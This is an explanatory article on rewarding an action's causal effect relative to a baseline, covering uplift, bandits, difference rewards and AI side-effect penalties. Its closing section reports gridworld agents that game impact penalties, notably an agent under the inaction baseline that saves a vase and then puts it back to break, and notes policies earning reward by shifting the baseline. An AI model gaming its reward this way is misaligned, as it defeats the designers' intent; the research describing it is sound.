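# Rewarding an action's causal effect relative to a baseline when training policies

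## Outcomes, effects and baselines

In machine learning, a policy is a rule, usually learned from data, that chooses an action based on the available information. Training adjusts the rule to increase a number called the reward. Designers most often set the reward equal to an outcome measured after the action, such as a sale, a click or a patient's recovery. This outcome reward gives the policy full credit even for results that would have happened anyway. An effect reward gives credit only for the estimated difference between what follows the action and what would have followed under some baseline, such as doing nothing. Designing an effect reward draws on two fields that developed largely separately. Causal inference studies how to determine what an action changed, and bandit theory studies how to choose well while still learning what the choices do.

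### Policies, actions and rewards

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses a doctor as its running example. A patient arrives with a medical history and vital signs, which are the context. The doctor picks a treatment, which is the action, and later sees how the patient fares, which gives the reward. The task is to use the contexts, actions and rewards recorded from many patients to learn a good policy, a mapping from contexts to treatments. In the news site example from *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the context is the reader's location and demographics, the action is the choice of article to display, and the reward is 1 if the reader clicks and 0 otherwise.

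An outcome reward is the same whether or not the action caused the outcome. A patient may recover because of the drug or because the illness had run its course. A reader may click on an article because the site showed it to her, or because she came to read it and would have found it anyway.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians make "what would have happened" precise by giving each unit (a patient, a customer, a week of trading) one outcome for every action that someone could take on it. These are its potential outcomes. With only two options, treating and leaving alone, unit i has an outcome Yᵢ(1) with treatment and an outcome Yᵢ(0) without it, and the causal effect of the treatment on that unit is

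τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

We can observe only one of a unit's potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) if it is treated and Yᵢ(0) if it is not. *Problem of causal inference*, a textbook section, gives the example of a patient called Joyce who would live four more years on the standard treatment and one more year after a new kind of surgery. The surgery's effect on her is therefore minus three years. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors see that she lives four more years, but nothing in her file shows how long she would have lived after surgery. Holland (1986) named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) points out that the obstacle is logical and not merely statistical. A longer file on Joyce would not help, because she cannot both have the surgery and not have it.

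*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes that the analyst needs outcomes from several units, since one unit never shows its outcome both with and without treatment. With several units, the analyst can estimate an average effect instead of the effect on one individual. An A/B test, for example, treats a random half of a population and takes the difference between the two halves' average outcomes as the average effect. Because chance alone decided who was treated, the untreated half can stand in for what the treated half would have done without treatment.

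Averaging effects across individuals loses information about each one. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) sort causal questions by the activity they call for. "What if I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?" is a question about doing, and experiments can answer it. "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" is a question about imagining, and in general experiments alone cannot answer it. An average effect answers a question about doing. A reward based on average effects can therefore be right about a type of customer or situation and still misjudge the particular case the policy is acting on.

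All of this notation relies on the assumption that a unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment. Without it, if each of N units may be treated or not, each unit has 2^N potential outcomes, as *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* also notes. With five customers, each has 32 potential outcomes instead of two. An effect of treating one person on another is called a spillover, or interference in statistics. Spillovers are not unusual. For example, a customer who gets a discount code may pass it to a neighbour.

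### Uplift

Uplift is the expected outcome under an action minus the expected outcome under the baseline. For units with context x, and doing nothing as the baseline, it is

uplift(x) = E[Y(1) | x] − E[Y(0) | x],

where E stands for the average over all units with that context. Statisticians know the same quantity as the conditional average treatment effect, an identity that Gutierrez and Gérardy (2016), in *Causal Inference and Uplift Modeling*, use to put the marketing literature and the statistical one into a single notation.

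Suppose a shop has five customers. Without promotions, customers 1 to 5 buy an average of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 items a week, respectively. The shop sends them a promotional email. Customer 1 likes it and buys more, customer 2 finds it irritating and buys a little less, and the rest ignore it.

| Customer | Items at baseline | Items with the email | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
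| 2 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 31 | +1 |

Suppose a shop sells 31 items in the week it sends an email and would have sold 30 without it. An outcome reward for sending the email is 31. An effect reward is 1, if the shop knows its baseline. The effect depends on the baseline as well as the action, so compared with a rival campaign that sells 32 items a week, the same email has an effect of −1.

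The model in Hsieh, Kasiviswanathan and Kveton (2022), in *Uplifting Bandits*, has exactly this shape. There are m observed variables, here the purchases of five customers, and the reward is their sum. Write μₐ(i) for the expected value of variable i under action a, and μ₀(i) for its expected value at baseline. With r(a) and r(0) for the two expected totals, the uplift of action a is

u(a) = Σᵢ [μₐ(i) − μ₀(i)] = r(a) − r(0).

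An action affects a variable if it changes that variable's distribution. Unaffected variables contribute zero to the sum, so the sum only needs to include the affected ones. Each action affects at most L variables. In the shop, m is 5 and the email affects 2 variables. Hsieh and colleagues expect L to be far smaller than m in many businesses. For example, a discount scheme covers a handful of products, and a film recommender promotes a small fraction of its catalogue to any one user.

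Negative effects like the −1 in the table also occur in practice. *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* (Radcliffe and Surry, 2011) describes a mobile operator whose campaign to keep customers raised the share who left from 9% to 10%. When the operator targeted only the 30% of customers that an uplift model selected, the share fell below 8%.

The numbers so far are averages, but actual purchases vary. In a given week customer 1 might buy 15 items or 8, whatever the shop does. This variation around the expected value is noise, and an uplift of 1 is small beside it. Suppose each customer's purchases vary from week to week with a standard deviation of 3, independently of the others. To estimate the email's uplift with a standard error of half an item, the shop needs about 180 weeks of emails if it uses the total, but only 72 if it knows which two customers the email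 affects and counts only their purchases. If all five customers' purchases rise and fall together, say with the season, the figures become 900 and 144. In both cases, including customers 3, 4 and 5 in the total only adds noise. Hsieh and colleagues, who allow for such correlation, show that leaving out unaffected outcomes gives a smaller bound on how much the learner loses while it learns. When purchases rise and fall together, the shop could need even fewer weeks if it tracked customers 3, 4 and 5 separately. It could use a dip in their purchases to estimate how much of that week's change was due to the season, then subtract that from the figures for customers 1 and 2. Hsieh and colleagues note that a learner who knows how the noise is correlated can use this to lower its losses, but they leave it to future work.

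### Bandits, regret and the gap

Few shops would send the same email for 900 weeks to measure it. They would rather learn and sell at the same time, and the simplest model of that problem is the bandit. The name comes from a gambler in front of several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, which look alike and pay differently. In each of T rounds an algorithm picks one of K actions and receives a reward. Each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution that the algorithm does not know, and today's choice has no influence on tomorrow's options. (Where it does, reinforcement learning relies on a related comparison, the advantage, which sets an action against the policy's average action in the same state.)

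The problem is hard because the learner sees only the result of the action it chose. This is the fundamental problem of causal inference again, in a setting where the learner's own choices determine which results stay hidden. Some repeated decisions reveal every action's result. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* contrasts the news site with an investor who buys one stock each morning and can see that evening how all the others did. The model of Hsieh and colleagues lies in between in an unusual way, because the shop sees each of the five customers' purchases separately, but only under the action it took that week.

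The usual measure of success is regret, the expected reward lost, over all rounds, by not always taking the best action. Let r* be the expected reward of the best action. The gap of action a is Δ(a) = r* − r(a), and if the algorithm takes action a on N(a) occasions, then

regret = Σₐ N(a) · Δ(a).

Suppose the shop could also offer free delivery, which raises expected sales to 33, or run a pop-up advert, which lowers them to 29. Free delivery is the best option, so the email has a gap of 2 and the pop-up a gap of 4. If the shop sends the email in 20 of 100 weeks, runs the pop-up in 5 and offers free delivery in the rest, its regret is 20 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 60 items.

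Regret and uplift are both differences, but uplift compares an action with the baseline, while regret compares it with the best action available. A shop that sends the email every week for 100 weeks sells 100 more items than it would by doing nothing, but it has a regret of 200 because free delivery would have sold two more items each week. This weekly gap is the same whether it is calculated from outcomes (33 − 31) or from uplifts (3 − 1).

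### Upper confidence bounds

A strategy that tries every action once and then always takes the one with the best average so far can get stuck on a worse action. Foster and Rakhlin show this with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The risky action gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is higher by 1/4. With probability 1/4, the risky action gives 0 on its first trial, and the strategy never tries it again. Over 1,000 rounds, such a run has a regret of about 250, and the regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds. One fix is to pick an action at random in some share of the rounds. This works, but the algorithm keeps trying actions that the data have already ruled out.

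An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm is more economical. It scores each action by its average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest score. In the version called UCB1, for rewards between 0 and 1,

score(a) = average(a) + √(2 ln T / n(a)),

where n(a) counts how often the algorithm has taken action a. A high score can have two causes: the action has paid well, or the algorithm has hardly tried it. Either is a reason to take it, and if it disappoints, the margin shrinks and the score comes down.

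In the example where the simple strategy got stuck, with T = 1,000, the margin after a single trial is 3.72. If the risky action's first trial gave no reward, it scores 3.72 and the safe action scores 4.22, so the algorithm takes the safe action. That second trial cuts the safe action's margin to 2.63 and its score to 3.13. The risky action now has the higher score, so the algorithm tries it again in the fourth round.

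The margin is wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T², every action's true mean stays within one margin of its average throughout. When this holds, the best action's score is at least r*. The algorithm takes the action with the highest score, so that action's score is also at least r*. No action's score can exceed its true mean by more than two margins, so the gap of the action taken is at most twice its margin. Because an action's margin shrinks as it is tried more, an action with gap Δ gets at most about 8 ln T / Δ² trials. This bound is more useful over long runs. For a gap of 1/4, it is a weak limit of 884 trials out of 1,000, but a strong one of 1,474 out of 100,000.

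### Where the idea comes from

The potential-outcome notation goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on agricultural field trials. *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008) credits Neyman with its formal use in randomised experiments, and finds that before 1974 everyone studying non-randomised data seemed to write only of observed outcomes. In 1974 the statistician Donald Rubin extended the notation to non-randomised data. Bandit problems originated in medicine. William Thompson studied them in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where it is important to give as few patients as possible the worse drug.

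The idea of predicting uplift came from direct marketing. Radcliffe and Surry date their interest to around 1996 and published a method in 1999 under the name "differential response"; other groups arrived at the same problem separately and called it incremental value, true lift or net lift. They objected to "response models", which estimate the chance that a customer buys after a mailing. An uplift model estimates that chance minus the chance that the same kind of customer buys without a mailing. In the Stochastic Solutions paper *Generating Incremental Sales* (2007), Radcliffe objected that marketers routinely held back a control group to measure the extra sales from a campaign but still chose whom to target with models that ignored it. In the best-known example, US Bank made money by mailing its whole customer base. Mailing the 30% whom a response model ranked highest produced almost no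 extra sales, because those people would have bought anyway. Mailing a different 30%, chosen by an uplift model, produced 90% of the extra sales of the full mailing. Radcliffe and Surry developed uplift software commercially and chose which successes to report, so the case is good evidence that response models can fail this way but weaker evidence of how often they do.

Uplift modelling and bandits then stayed mostly separate. *Uplifting Bandits* (Hsieh et al., 2022) describes uplift modelling as working offline, from data already gathered, and bandits as working online, gathering data as they go. Few earlier papers had combined the two, and its explanation is that a standard bandit algorithm can usually maximise uplift if the reward is redefined. The paper added a case in which estimating uplift makes learning faster, where each action affects only a few of the variables that make up the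 reward.

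## Deciding whether to reward the effect or the outcome

Switching from an outcome reward to an effect reward can change which action is best only if the policy's choices influence the baseline that the designer subtracts. If they don't, the only advantage of the effect reward is that a policy may learn from it faster.

### When both rewards favour the same action

Write r(a) for the expected outcome of action a and b for the baseline. For any two actions a and a′,

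[r(a) − b] − [r(a′) − b] = r(a) − r(a′).

Rewarding the effect instead of the outcome subtracts the same baseline from every action's reward, so the gaps between actions don't change. The best action therefore stays the same, and so does regret, which is a sum of gaps. This is why free delivery led the promotional email by 2 items a week under both measures. Hsieh and colleagues build their algorithms on this equivalence.

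The baseline may vary with the context. A hospital can subtract one figure for young patients and another for old ones, because each choice is between treatments for a single patient, whose baseline is the same whichever treatment the doctor picks. The proof holds even if the figure is wrong. If the shop believes that it sells 28 items in a normal week when it sells 30, every promotion's uplift rises by 2 and free delivery still ranks first.

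Subtracting a fixed number does not reduce noise, however. If weekly sales swing by seven items, sales minus 30 swing by seven items too. The designer can reduce noise by leaving out customers whom the action does not affect, or by subtracting a different baseline for each customer. Suppose a bookshop tests an email on equal numbers of regulars, who buy an average of 20 books a year, and occasional customers, who buy an average of 2. Purchases have a standard deviation of 3 within each group, but about 9.5 across all customers, mostly because the two averages are so far apart. To estimate the email's effect with a standard error of half a book, the shop needs about 720 customers who get the email and 720 who do not. If it first subtracts 20 from each regular's purchases and 2 from each occasional customer's, it needs only 72 who get the email and 72 who do not.

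Leaving out unaffected customers gives each action its own baseline, so baseline errors no longer cancel when the shop compares actions. Suppose the email affects customers 1 and 2, who normally buy 18 items between them and buy 19 with the email, while free delivery affects customers 3 and 4 and adds 3 items. If the shop estimates the first pair's normal purchases at only 15, the email seems to add 4 items and looks better than free delivery. Hsieh and colleagues calculate how much past data a shop needs to rule out this mistake. The number of baseline records must grow at least in proportion to L²/Δ², where L is the number of variables an action affects and Δ is the gap.

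### When the reward counts only what the policy acted on

Suppose a streaming service can recommend one of two films to a user. She has a 50% chance of watching film A without a recommendation and a 55% chance with one. For film B, the chances are 2% and 20%.

| Recommended film | Expected views of that film | Expected views of both films | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

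If the service rewards views of the recommended film, the policy learns to recommend A, which the user would probably have watched anyway. The effect reward and a reward that counts everything she watches both favour B, by the same margin of 0.13. The mistake therefore comes from counting only part of the outcome. The service could correct it by counting views across the whole catalogue, as Hsieh and colleagues do in their film example, but the reward would then include noise from thousands of films it did not recommend.

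Pillai (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits*, sets out the algebra for advertising. Let aᵢ be 1 if the policy acts on item or person i and 0 if it does not. The outcomes of everything it acted on add up to

Σ aᵢYᵢ(1) = Σ aᵢ[Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)] + Σ aᵢYᵢ(0).

The last sum is what those items or people would have produced anyway. It does not cancel, because it contains aᵢ and the policy can therefore increase it by picking items with high baselines. Pillai points out that several recent papers on spending a limited advertising budget state their goal in this form.

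Some companies make the same mistake when they compare two recommender systems. Sato, Takemori and colleagues (2020) point out in *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* that some A/B tests compare the click rates on the items each system recommends. Assigning users to the systems at random does not fix this, because users might have clicked on those items without a recommendation. The comparison is sound where that cannot happen, as with adverts. Nobody can click on an advert they were not shown, so the baseline is zero and the outcome equals the effect. Sato and colleagues also note that most recommenders rely on the assumption that a recommendation raises the chance of a purchase in proportion to what it was before. If that were true, ranking by outcome would give the right order. It fails in the film example, where the recommendation multiplies the chance of a view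 by 1.1 for A and by 10 for B.

### When there are too few treatments to go round

Suppose a shop has 1,000 vouchers and two segments of 1,000 customers each. In segment A, 60% of customers buy without a voucher and 62% buy with one. In segment B, the figures are 5% and 15%.

| Who gets the vouchers | Purchases by voucher holders | Purchases by everyone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 650 | 0 |
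| Segment A | 620 | 670 | 20 |
| Segment B | 150 | 750 | 100 |

If the shop ranks customers by how likely they are to buy with a voucher, segment A gets all the vouchers and the shop gains 20 purchases. If it ranks them by uplift, segment B gets them and the shop gains 100. The cancellation argument still holds, because for any single customer a voucher raises both rewards by the same amount. But the shortage of vouchers forces the shop to compare customers with different baselines. With 2,000 vouchers the shop could give one to everybody, and the choice of reward would not matter.

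If some people cost more to treat than others, the policy should rank them by effect per dollar. Pillai derives that, with a fixed budget, the policy should treat a person if the expected effect divided by the cost exceeds a threshold λ, the number of extra purchases that one more dollar of budget would bring. If it costs $0.10 to reach a customer in segment A and $1 to reach one in segment B, and a dollar brings 0.2 extra purchases in A and 0.1 in B, then A should come first, even though the effect per customer is larger in B.

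The people least likely to act are not always the easiest to persuade, as the unlikely buyers were in the voucher example. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses a trial with over 53,000 students at community colleges in New York. Randomly chosen students got texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018. Athey and colleagues also compared ways of choosing whom to remind if the colleges could remind only some students. Starting with those least likely to apply, a common approach in practice, did very poorly. Starting with those most likely to apply did well, and starting with those in between did best. They estimate that reminding the right half of the students in 2017 would have achieved about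 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 50% for a random half.

Their best explanation is that a reminder multiplies any student's odds of applying by roughly the same factor. The factor that turns 37% into 43% is about 1.28. It moves a student from 5% to 6.3%, from 50% to 56%, or from 90% to 92%, so students in the middle gain the most. To use this model, a college only has to predict how likely each student is to apply without a reminder. The model substantially outperformed a causal forest, a machine learning method that estimates effects directly, because the forest's estimates were noisy. Predicting the untreated outcome can therefore help estimate an effect even where ranking people by that prediction would be a mistake.

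Ranking patients by risk or by estimated treatment effect sometimes fails to identify who benefits most. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) examines two trials of intensive blood-pressure treatment with about 13,600 patients between them. Neither the standard heart-risk scores nor estimates of the treatment's effect ranked patients by benefit significantly better than chance. Either the benefit varied little between patients or the trials were too small to show how it varied. In both cases, rewarding the estimated effect would have given a policy little information about which patients to treat.

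### The Criteo trial and a bandit with a budget

Much of the public evidence on uplift comes from the advertising company Criteo, which released records of about 14 million web users. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Individual Treatment Effect Prediction and Uplift Modeling* (Diemert, Betlei and colleagues, 2021) describes how Criteo collected them. In several randomised trials, it withheld its adverts from some users and made the rest eligible for them. The eligible users count as "treated", though not all of them saw an advert. Criteo then recorded for two weeks whether each user visited the advertiser's site and whether they converted, usually by buying something.

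In the sample of 1.4 million users that Pillai drew from this dataset, 0.31% of treated users converted, against 0.20% of the control group. About two thirds of the treated users' conversions would therefore have happened anyway, but an outcome reward would credit the adverts with those too. This ratio describes the dataset and not Criteo's business, because Criteo removed records unevenly before publication so that nobody could work out the original effect, as Diemert and colleagues explain.

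Ranking users by outcome does little harm in this dataset, even though so many conversions would have happened without the adverts. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules* compares two rankings, one by the chance of converting without adverts and the other by estimated uplift, using 320,000 users to build them and another 320,000 to test them. Both were better than a random order, and for conversions they did not differ significantly. For visits, ranking by uplift did better only if the advertiser treated fewer than about 10% of users. Ranking by outcome probably did well because the users most inclined to buy were also among those the adverts affected most, unlike in the voucher example.

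Pillai used the data to test a budget-constrained causal bandit, an algorithm that learns an advert's effects while spending its budget. Users arrive one at a time, each with a cost. The algorithm uses separate models to predict whether a user will convert with the advert and without it, and takes the difference as its estimate of the effect. It adds a random bonus, which varies most when data are scarce, so that it sometimes tries users it would otherwise pass over. It then divides the sum by the user's cost and shows the advert if the result exceeds a threshold, which rises when the algorithm is spending too fast. To evaluate the algorithm, Pillai replayed the Criteo trial, counting a user's outcome when the algorithm's decision matched what Criteo had done and skipping the user otherwise.

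With a budget of $1,000, the algorithm averaged 12.2 conversions, against 5.1 for Pillai's adaptation of the bandit from Hsieh and colleagues. With $8,000, it averaged 63.5, against 35.7. Pillai also compared the algorithm, at a budget of $5,000, with a conventional uplift model trained in advance on past records. The algorithm started with no records and averaged 49 conversions. The uplift model averaged 7 with 1,000 records and 47 with 5,000. With 7,500 or more, it did significantly better than the algorithm, and with 50,000 it reached 107.

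These scores are weaker evidence for effect rewards than they seem, because they count all conversions among treated users, a measure that Pillai rejects as a goal. Pillai argues that the algorithms would rank the same if the scores measured the effect instead, since conversions that would have happened anyway add at most 100 to any score and differ much less than that between algorithms. But the scores range from only 4 to 107, so an addition of up to 100 could be large relative to them.

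Pillai's figures for a separate set of $5,000 runs suggest that the advantage also came from finding cheaper users. The new algorithm treated about 12,600 users, while standard Thompson sampling, a bandit method that here ignores both costs and differences between users, treated about 6,500. At the average conversion rate of 0.31%, random groups of those sizes would produce 39 and 20 conversions. The algorithms produced 46 and 20, so most of the lead over Thompson sampling came from finding cheaper users. Pillai generated the costs artificially because the dataset contains none.

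### Effect rewards in deployed systems

*From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's switch from choosing members for marketing in its feed by predicted response to ranking them by estimated uplift. The new system allocates messages within budgets and other limits, and sends nothing when the estimates show no gain. In an eight-week live A/B test, it raised the company's measure of long-term value by 7.20% (p = 0.041, 95% confidence interval 0.31% to 14.09%). The new system also explored and allocated differently, so the test cannot show how much of the gain came from the uplift estimates. In a simulation on public data with the allocation method held fixed, switching from predicted response to uplift raised the average net return per user from $0.39 to $0.46, but the margins of error, $0.18 and $0.13 respectively, were larger than the difference.

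Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports company, went further and made uplift the reward of a bandit. Its users paid to enter contests in which they picked a team of real athletes and won money if the athletes played well. Agrawal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization*, describe a bandit that adjusted how many entries the contests allowed. It divided some of the contests into four groups and made each group larger, smaller or left it alone, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible actions. The baseline was to leave all four alone. The reward for action a was

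R(a) = 0.5 · ΔY₁(a) + 0.5 · ΔY₂(a) + 1.0 · ΔY₃(a),

where ΔYₖ(a) is the value of measure k under action a minus its value under the baseline. Y₁ is short-term engagement, Y₂ is a short-term measure that Dream11 had found to track long-term retention, and Y₃ is revenue, defined as the total entry fees a user paid.

In a trial on 6 million users in February and March 2025, revenue rose by 0.42% (p = 0.041) compared with the existing catalogue. Dream11 extended the system to all its users in May and measured a rise of 0.51% (p = 0.034). The number of daily users did not change significantly in either period. Both comparisons were with the existing catalogue, not with a bandit rewarded for the outcome, so they show that the whole system raised revenue but not that the effect reward caused the rise.

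By the cancellation argument, subtracting the baseline cannot change which catalogue is best for a given group of users. The subtraction may still have helped Dream11, because the system borrows estimates between groups. If a small group has too little data on an action to show a significant effect, the system uses the figure from a larger group that contains it. Suppose heavy spenders pay 900 rupees each under the baseline and 920 with larger contests. There is too little data on how they respond to smaller contests, so the system uses the figure for all users, who pay 95 under the baseline and 125 with smaller contests. Borrowing outcomes would mean comparing 920 with 125, which would make smaller contests look far worse, whereas borrowing uplifts means comparing 20 with 30. The borrowed uplift may still be wrong for heavy spenders, but it is on a comparable scale. In simulations, borrowing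 reduced regret by 4% to 5%, though Agrawal and colleagues did not test borrowing outcomes.

### Do heavy users mislead an ordinary bandit?

Agrawal and colleagues give a different reason for rewarding uplift. They worry that an ordinary bandit will overestimate the value of actions that happened to be shown to "power users", who spend a lot whatever the catalogue, and will then show those actions to everyone.

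This cannot happen systematically if the bandit assigns actions at random. Suppose half the users spend 100 a week, the other half spend 10, and larger contests make everyone spend 1 less. With random assignment, both groups see each catalogue equally often on average. Average spending is 54 with larger contests and 55 without them, so the bandit learns to leave the contests alone. One catalogue may get more heavy users by chance, which adds noise to the comparison but does not bias it.

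The worry is justified if the data come from an earlier system that treated heavy users differently. If that system showed larger contests to 80% of heavy users and 20% of light users, average spending is 81 with larger contests and 28 without. Subtracting the overall baseline of 55 from both figures does not change the error. Subtracting each user's own baseline, 100 or 10, corrects it and gives −1 with larger contests and 0 without. But this requires a record of which users are heavy spenders, and a bandit with that record can compare spending with and without larger contests separately for heavy users (99 against 100) and light users (9 against 10). It doesn't need an effect reward if its model is flexible enough to distinguish the two groups. Dream11's system recorded users' recent transactions and past participation, so the argument provides little reason to prefer uplift there.

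Rewarding the effect also doesn't stop heavy users from dominating the average. If a new catalogue makes heavy users spend 10 more and light users spend 2 less, and there are equal numbers of each, the average uplift is +4. A policy that must choose one catalogue for everybody will therefore adopt the new one whether it is rewarded for the effect or the outcome. To give light users something better, the policy has to choose catalogues based on the type of user.

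### A badly chosen outcome

The cancellation argument also implies that subtracting a baseline won't fix an outcome reward that measures the wrong thing. If the outcome reward ranks a harmful action first, the effect reward will too. For example, if a site rewards clicks and ends up with misleading headlines, rewarding extra clicks relative to a baseline would produce the same headlines, because they do cause people to click.

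At Dream11, the measure with the largest weight was the money that users paid to enter contests. An increase meant that the catalogue had caused people to stake more. The formula had no term for users' losses or for the risk that the government would object to the business itself, so even a perfect estimate of the uplift in entry fees would have left both out of the reward. In August 2025 India passed a law against online games played for money, which took effect on 1 October, according to Mint's *Dream11 completes pivot to a global sports engagement platform*. The law applied to the whole industry and not to Dream11's catalogue in particular. Kawale writes in *Dream Money to wind down ops after RMG ban derails Dream11 diversification* that the ban wiped out more than 95% of the company's revenue overnight.

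## Choosing what the action is compared with

For a single choice, changing the baseline shifts every action's reward by the same amount, as it did when the shop compared its email with a rival campaign. The baseline matters more over a series of choices, because what happens by default on Thursday may depend on what the policy did on Monday. The policy could then earn reward by changing the default instead of improving the outcome.

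The closest comparisons of baselines come from research on side effects, the damage an AI system does while pursuing its goal. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase. Researchers wanted to penalise AI systems for disturbing the world, so they had to decide what counts as an undisturbed world.

### Doing nothing, or doing the usual thing

The simplest baseline, and the one in the uplift formula, is an action that does nothing, written ∅. This suits an email or an advert, where sending nothing is a real option and usually a harmless one. In medicine, leaving a patient untreated may not be a serious option. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, therefore allow any default action or policy, such as a placebo in a drug trial or standard clinical practice in a case of alleged negligence. With a fixed reference policy π₀, the reward for action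 a in context x is

E[Y(a) | x] − E[Y(π₀) | x],

where Y(π₀) is the outcome when π₀ chooses the action. Neither baseline changes which action is best. (The reference in an advantage, the learning policy's own average action, shifts as the policy improves.)

Doing nothing can be unsafe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an AI system driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Suppose a crash has a value of −1,000, careless driving −10 and careful driving 0. Relative to doing nothing, careless driving has an effect of 990 and careful driving an effect of 1,000. Rewarding the effect still favours careful driving by 10, so the policy learns to drive carefully, but the designer can learn very little from a score of 990 about whether the driving is good.

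The reference can change the ranking once the designer weighs losses more heavily than gains. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, which is an effect of 30 percentage points. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it, while treatment 1 kills nobody. They prove that the expected effect always equals expected benefit minus expected harm, which here gives 30 − 0 for treatment 1 and 40 − 10 for treatment 2. A reward based only on the effect therefore scores the two treatments equally, and adding a penalty for harm makes treatment 1 score higher.

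Now suppose the default is treatment 2, because it is the standard of care. Treatment 2 then counts as harmless, because it is compared with itself. If the two treatments succeed or fail independently in each patient, 16% of patients would die under treatment 1 but survive under treatment 2, so the same penalty now favours treatment 2 even though it kills some patients. A designer who penalises harm therefore has to justify the choice of default, which is unnecessary when rewarding the plain difference.

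### Replacing one member of a team

When several agents share one result, the designer can compare it with what the team would have achieved if one agent had acted differently. Let G be the team's result, aᵢ the action of agent i and cᵢ a fixed default action. The difference reward for agent i is

Dᵢ = G(a₁, …, aᵢ, …, aₙ) − G(a₁, …, cᵢ, …, aₙ).

Suppose a salesperson can work her own street or a colleague's. On her own street she sells 10 items, 4 of which the team would have sold without her. On the colleague's street she sells 12, but the team would have sold 9 of those anyway. A commission on personal sales would be higher on the colleague's street. The difference reward is 6 for her own street and 3 for the colleague's, and the team's total is also higher when she works her own.

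*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls an agent's reward "factored" if the whole system benefits whenever that reward rises. Every difference reward has this property, according to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, and *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* notes that the default can be any fixed action. Difference rewards are factored because agent i cannot change the subtracted term when the other agents' actions are held fixed. They are also less noisy, because random variation in the other agents' actions appears in both terms and cancels.

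The argument fails if teammates react to what the agent does. Gonzalez, Iyer and Tumer, in *Influence Based Reward Shaping Without A Heuristic*, simulate a drone and a rover. The team's score depends on how close the rover gets to a target, but only the drone can detect the target, so the rover has to follow the drone. If the designer deletes the drone from the record of a run and recomputes the score, the rover's path doesn't change, so neither does the score. The drone gets a difference reward of zero however well it guided the rover, because its guidance raised the baseline as much as the result.

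One remedy, called an indirect difference reward, is to delete the teammates that the agent influenced as well. With the drone and the rover gone, nobody reaches the target, so the drone gets the credit. The designer has to know who influenced whom. Gonzalez and colleagues tested for this influence by freezing the drone in 50 runs. The rover stayed near its starting point and moved between only four positions, whereas it reached the target whenever the drone was free to move.

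*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian et al., 2026) studies teams whose agents act in a fixed order. Its baseline keeps what earlier agents did, averages over the actions the current agent might have taken, and lets later agents respond to each of them. The baseline depends only on what happened before the agent acted, so the agent's action cannot change it, and the agent still gets credit for helping later agents. In teams of language models, the method reduced regret during training by 17% on science questions compared with the best similar method, and by 61% on Python coding compared with a method that gives every agent the whole team's reward.

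### Three baselines for side effects

A single agent that acts many times raises the further question of how far back the comparison should start. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent the reward

task reward − β · d(sₜ; s′ₜ),

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, s′ₜ is a baseline state, d measures how far the first deviates from the second, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They compare three choices of s′ₜ:

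- The starting state, s₀, is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline, sₜ⁽⁰⁾, is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline, sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its last action.

They tested these in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to get to a goal square, which it can do equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. In the Vase world, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break unless the agent takes it off, which earns the agent 50 points.

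For each combination of baseline and deviation measure, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes, repeated this 20 times, and reported results for the best penalty weight. One of their measures, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to possible states:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

Here S is the set of all states. The value R(x; s) is 1 if the agent is already at s, decreases with the time it takes to reach s from x, and is 0 if the agent cannot reach s. With this measure, agents behaved as follows.

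| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish from the person | Saves the vase |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase |

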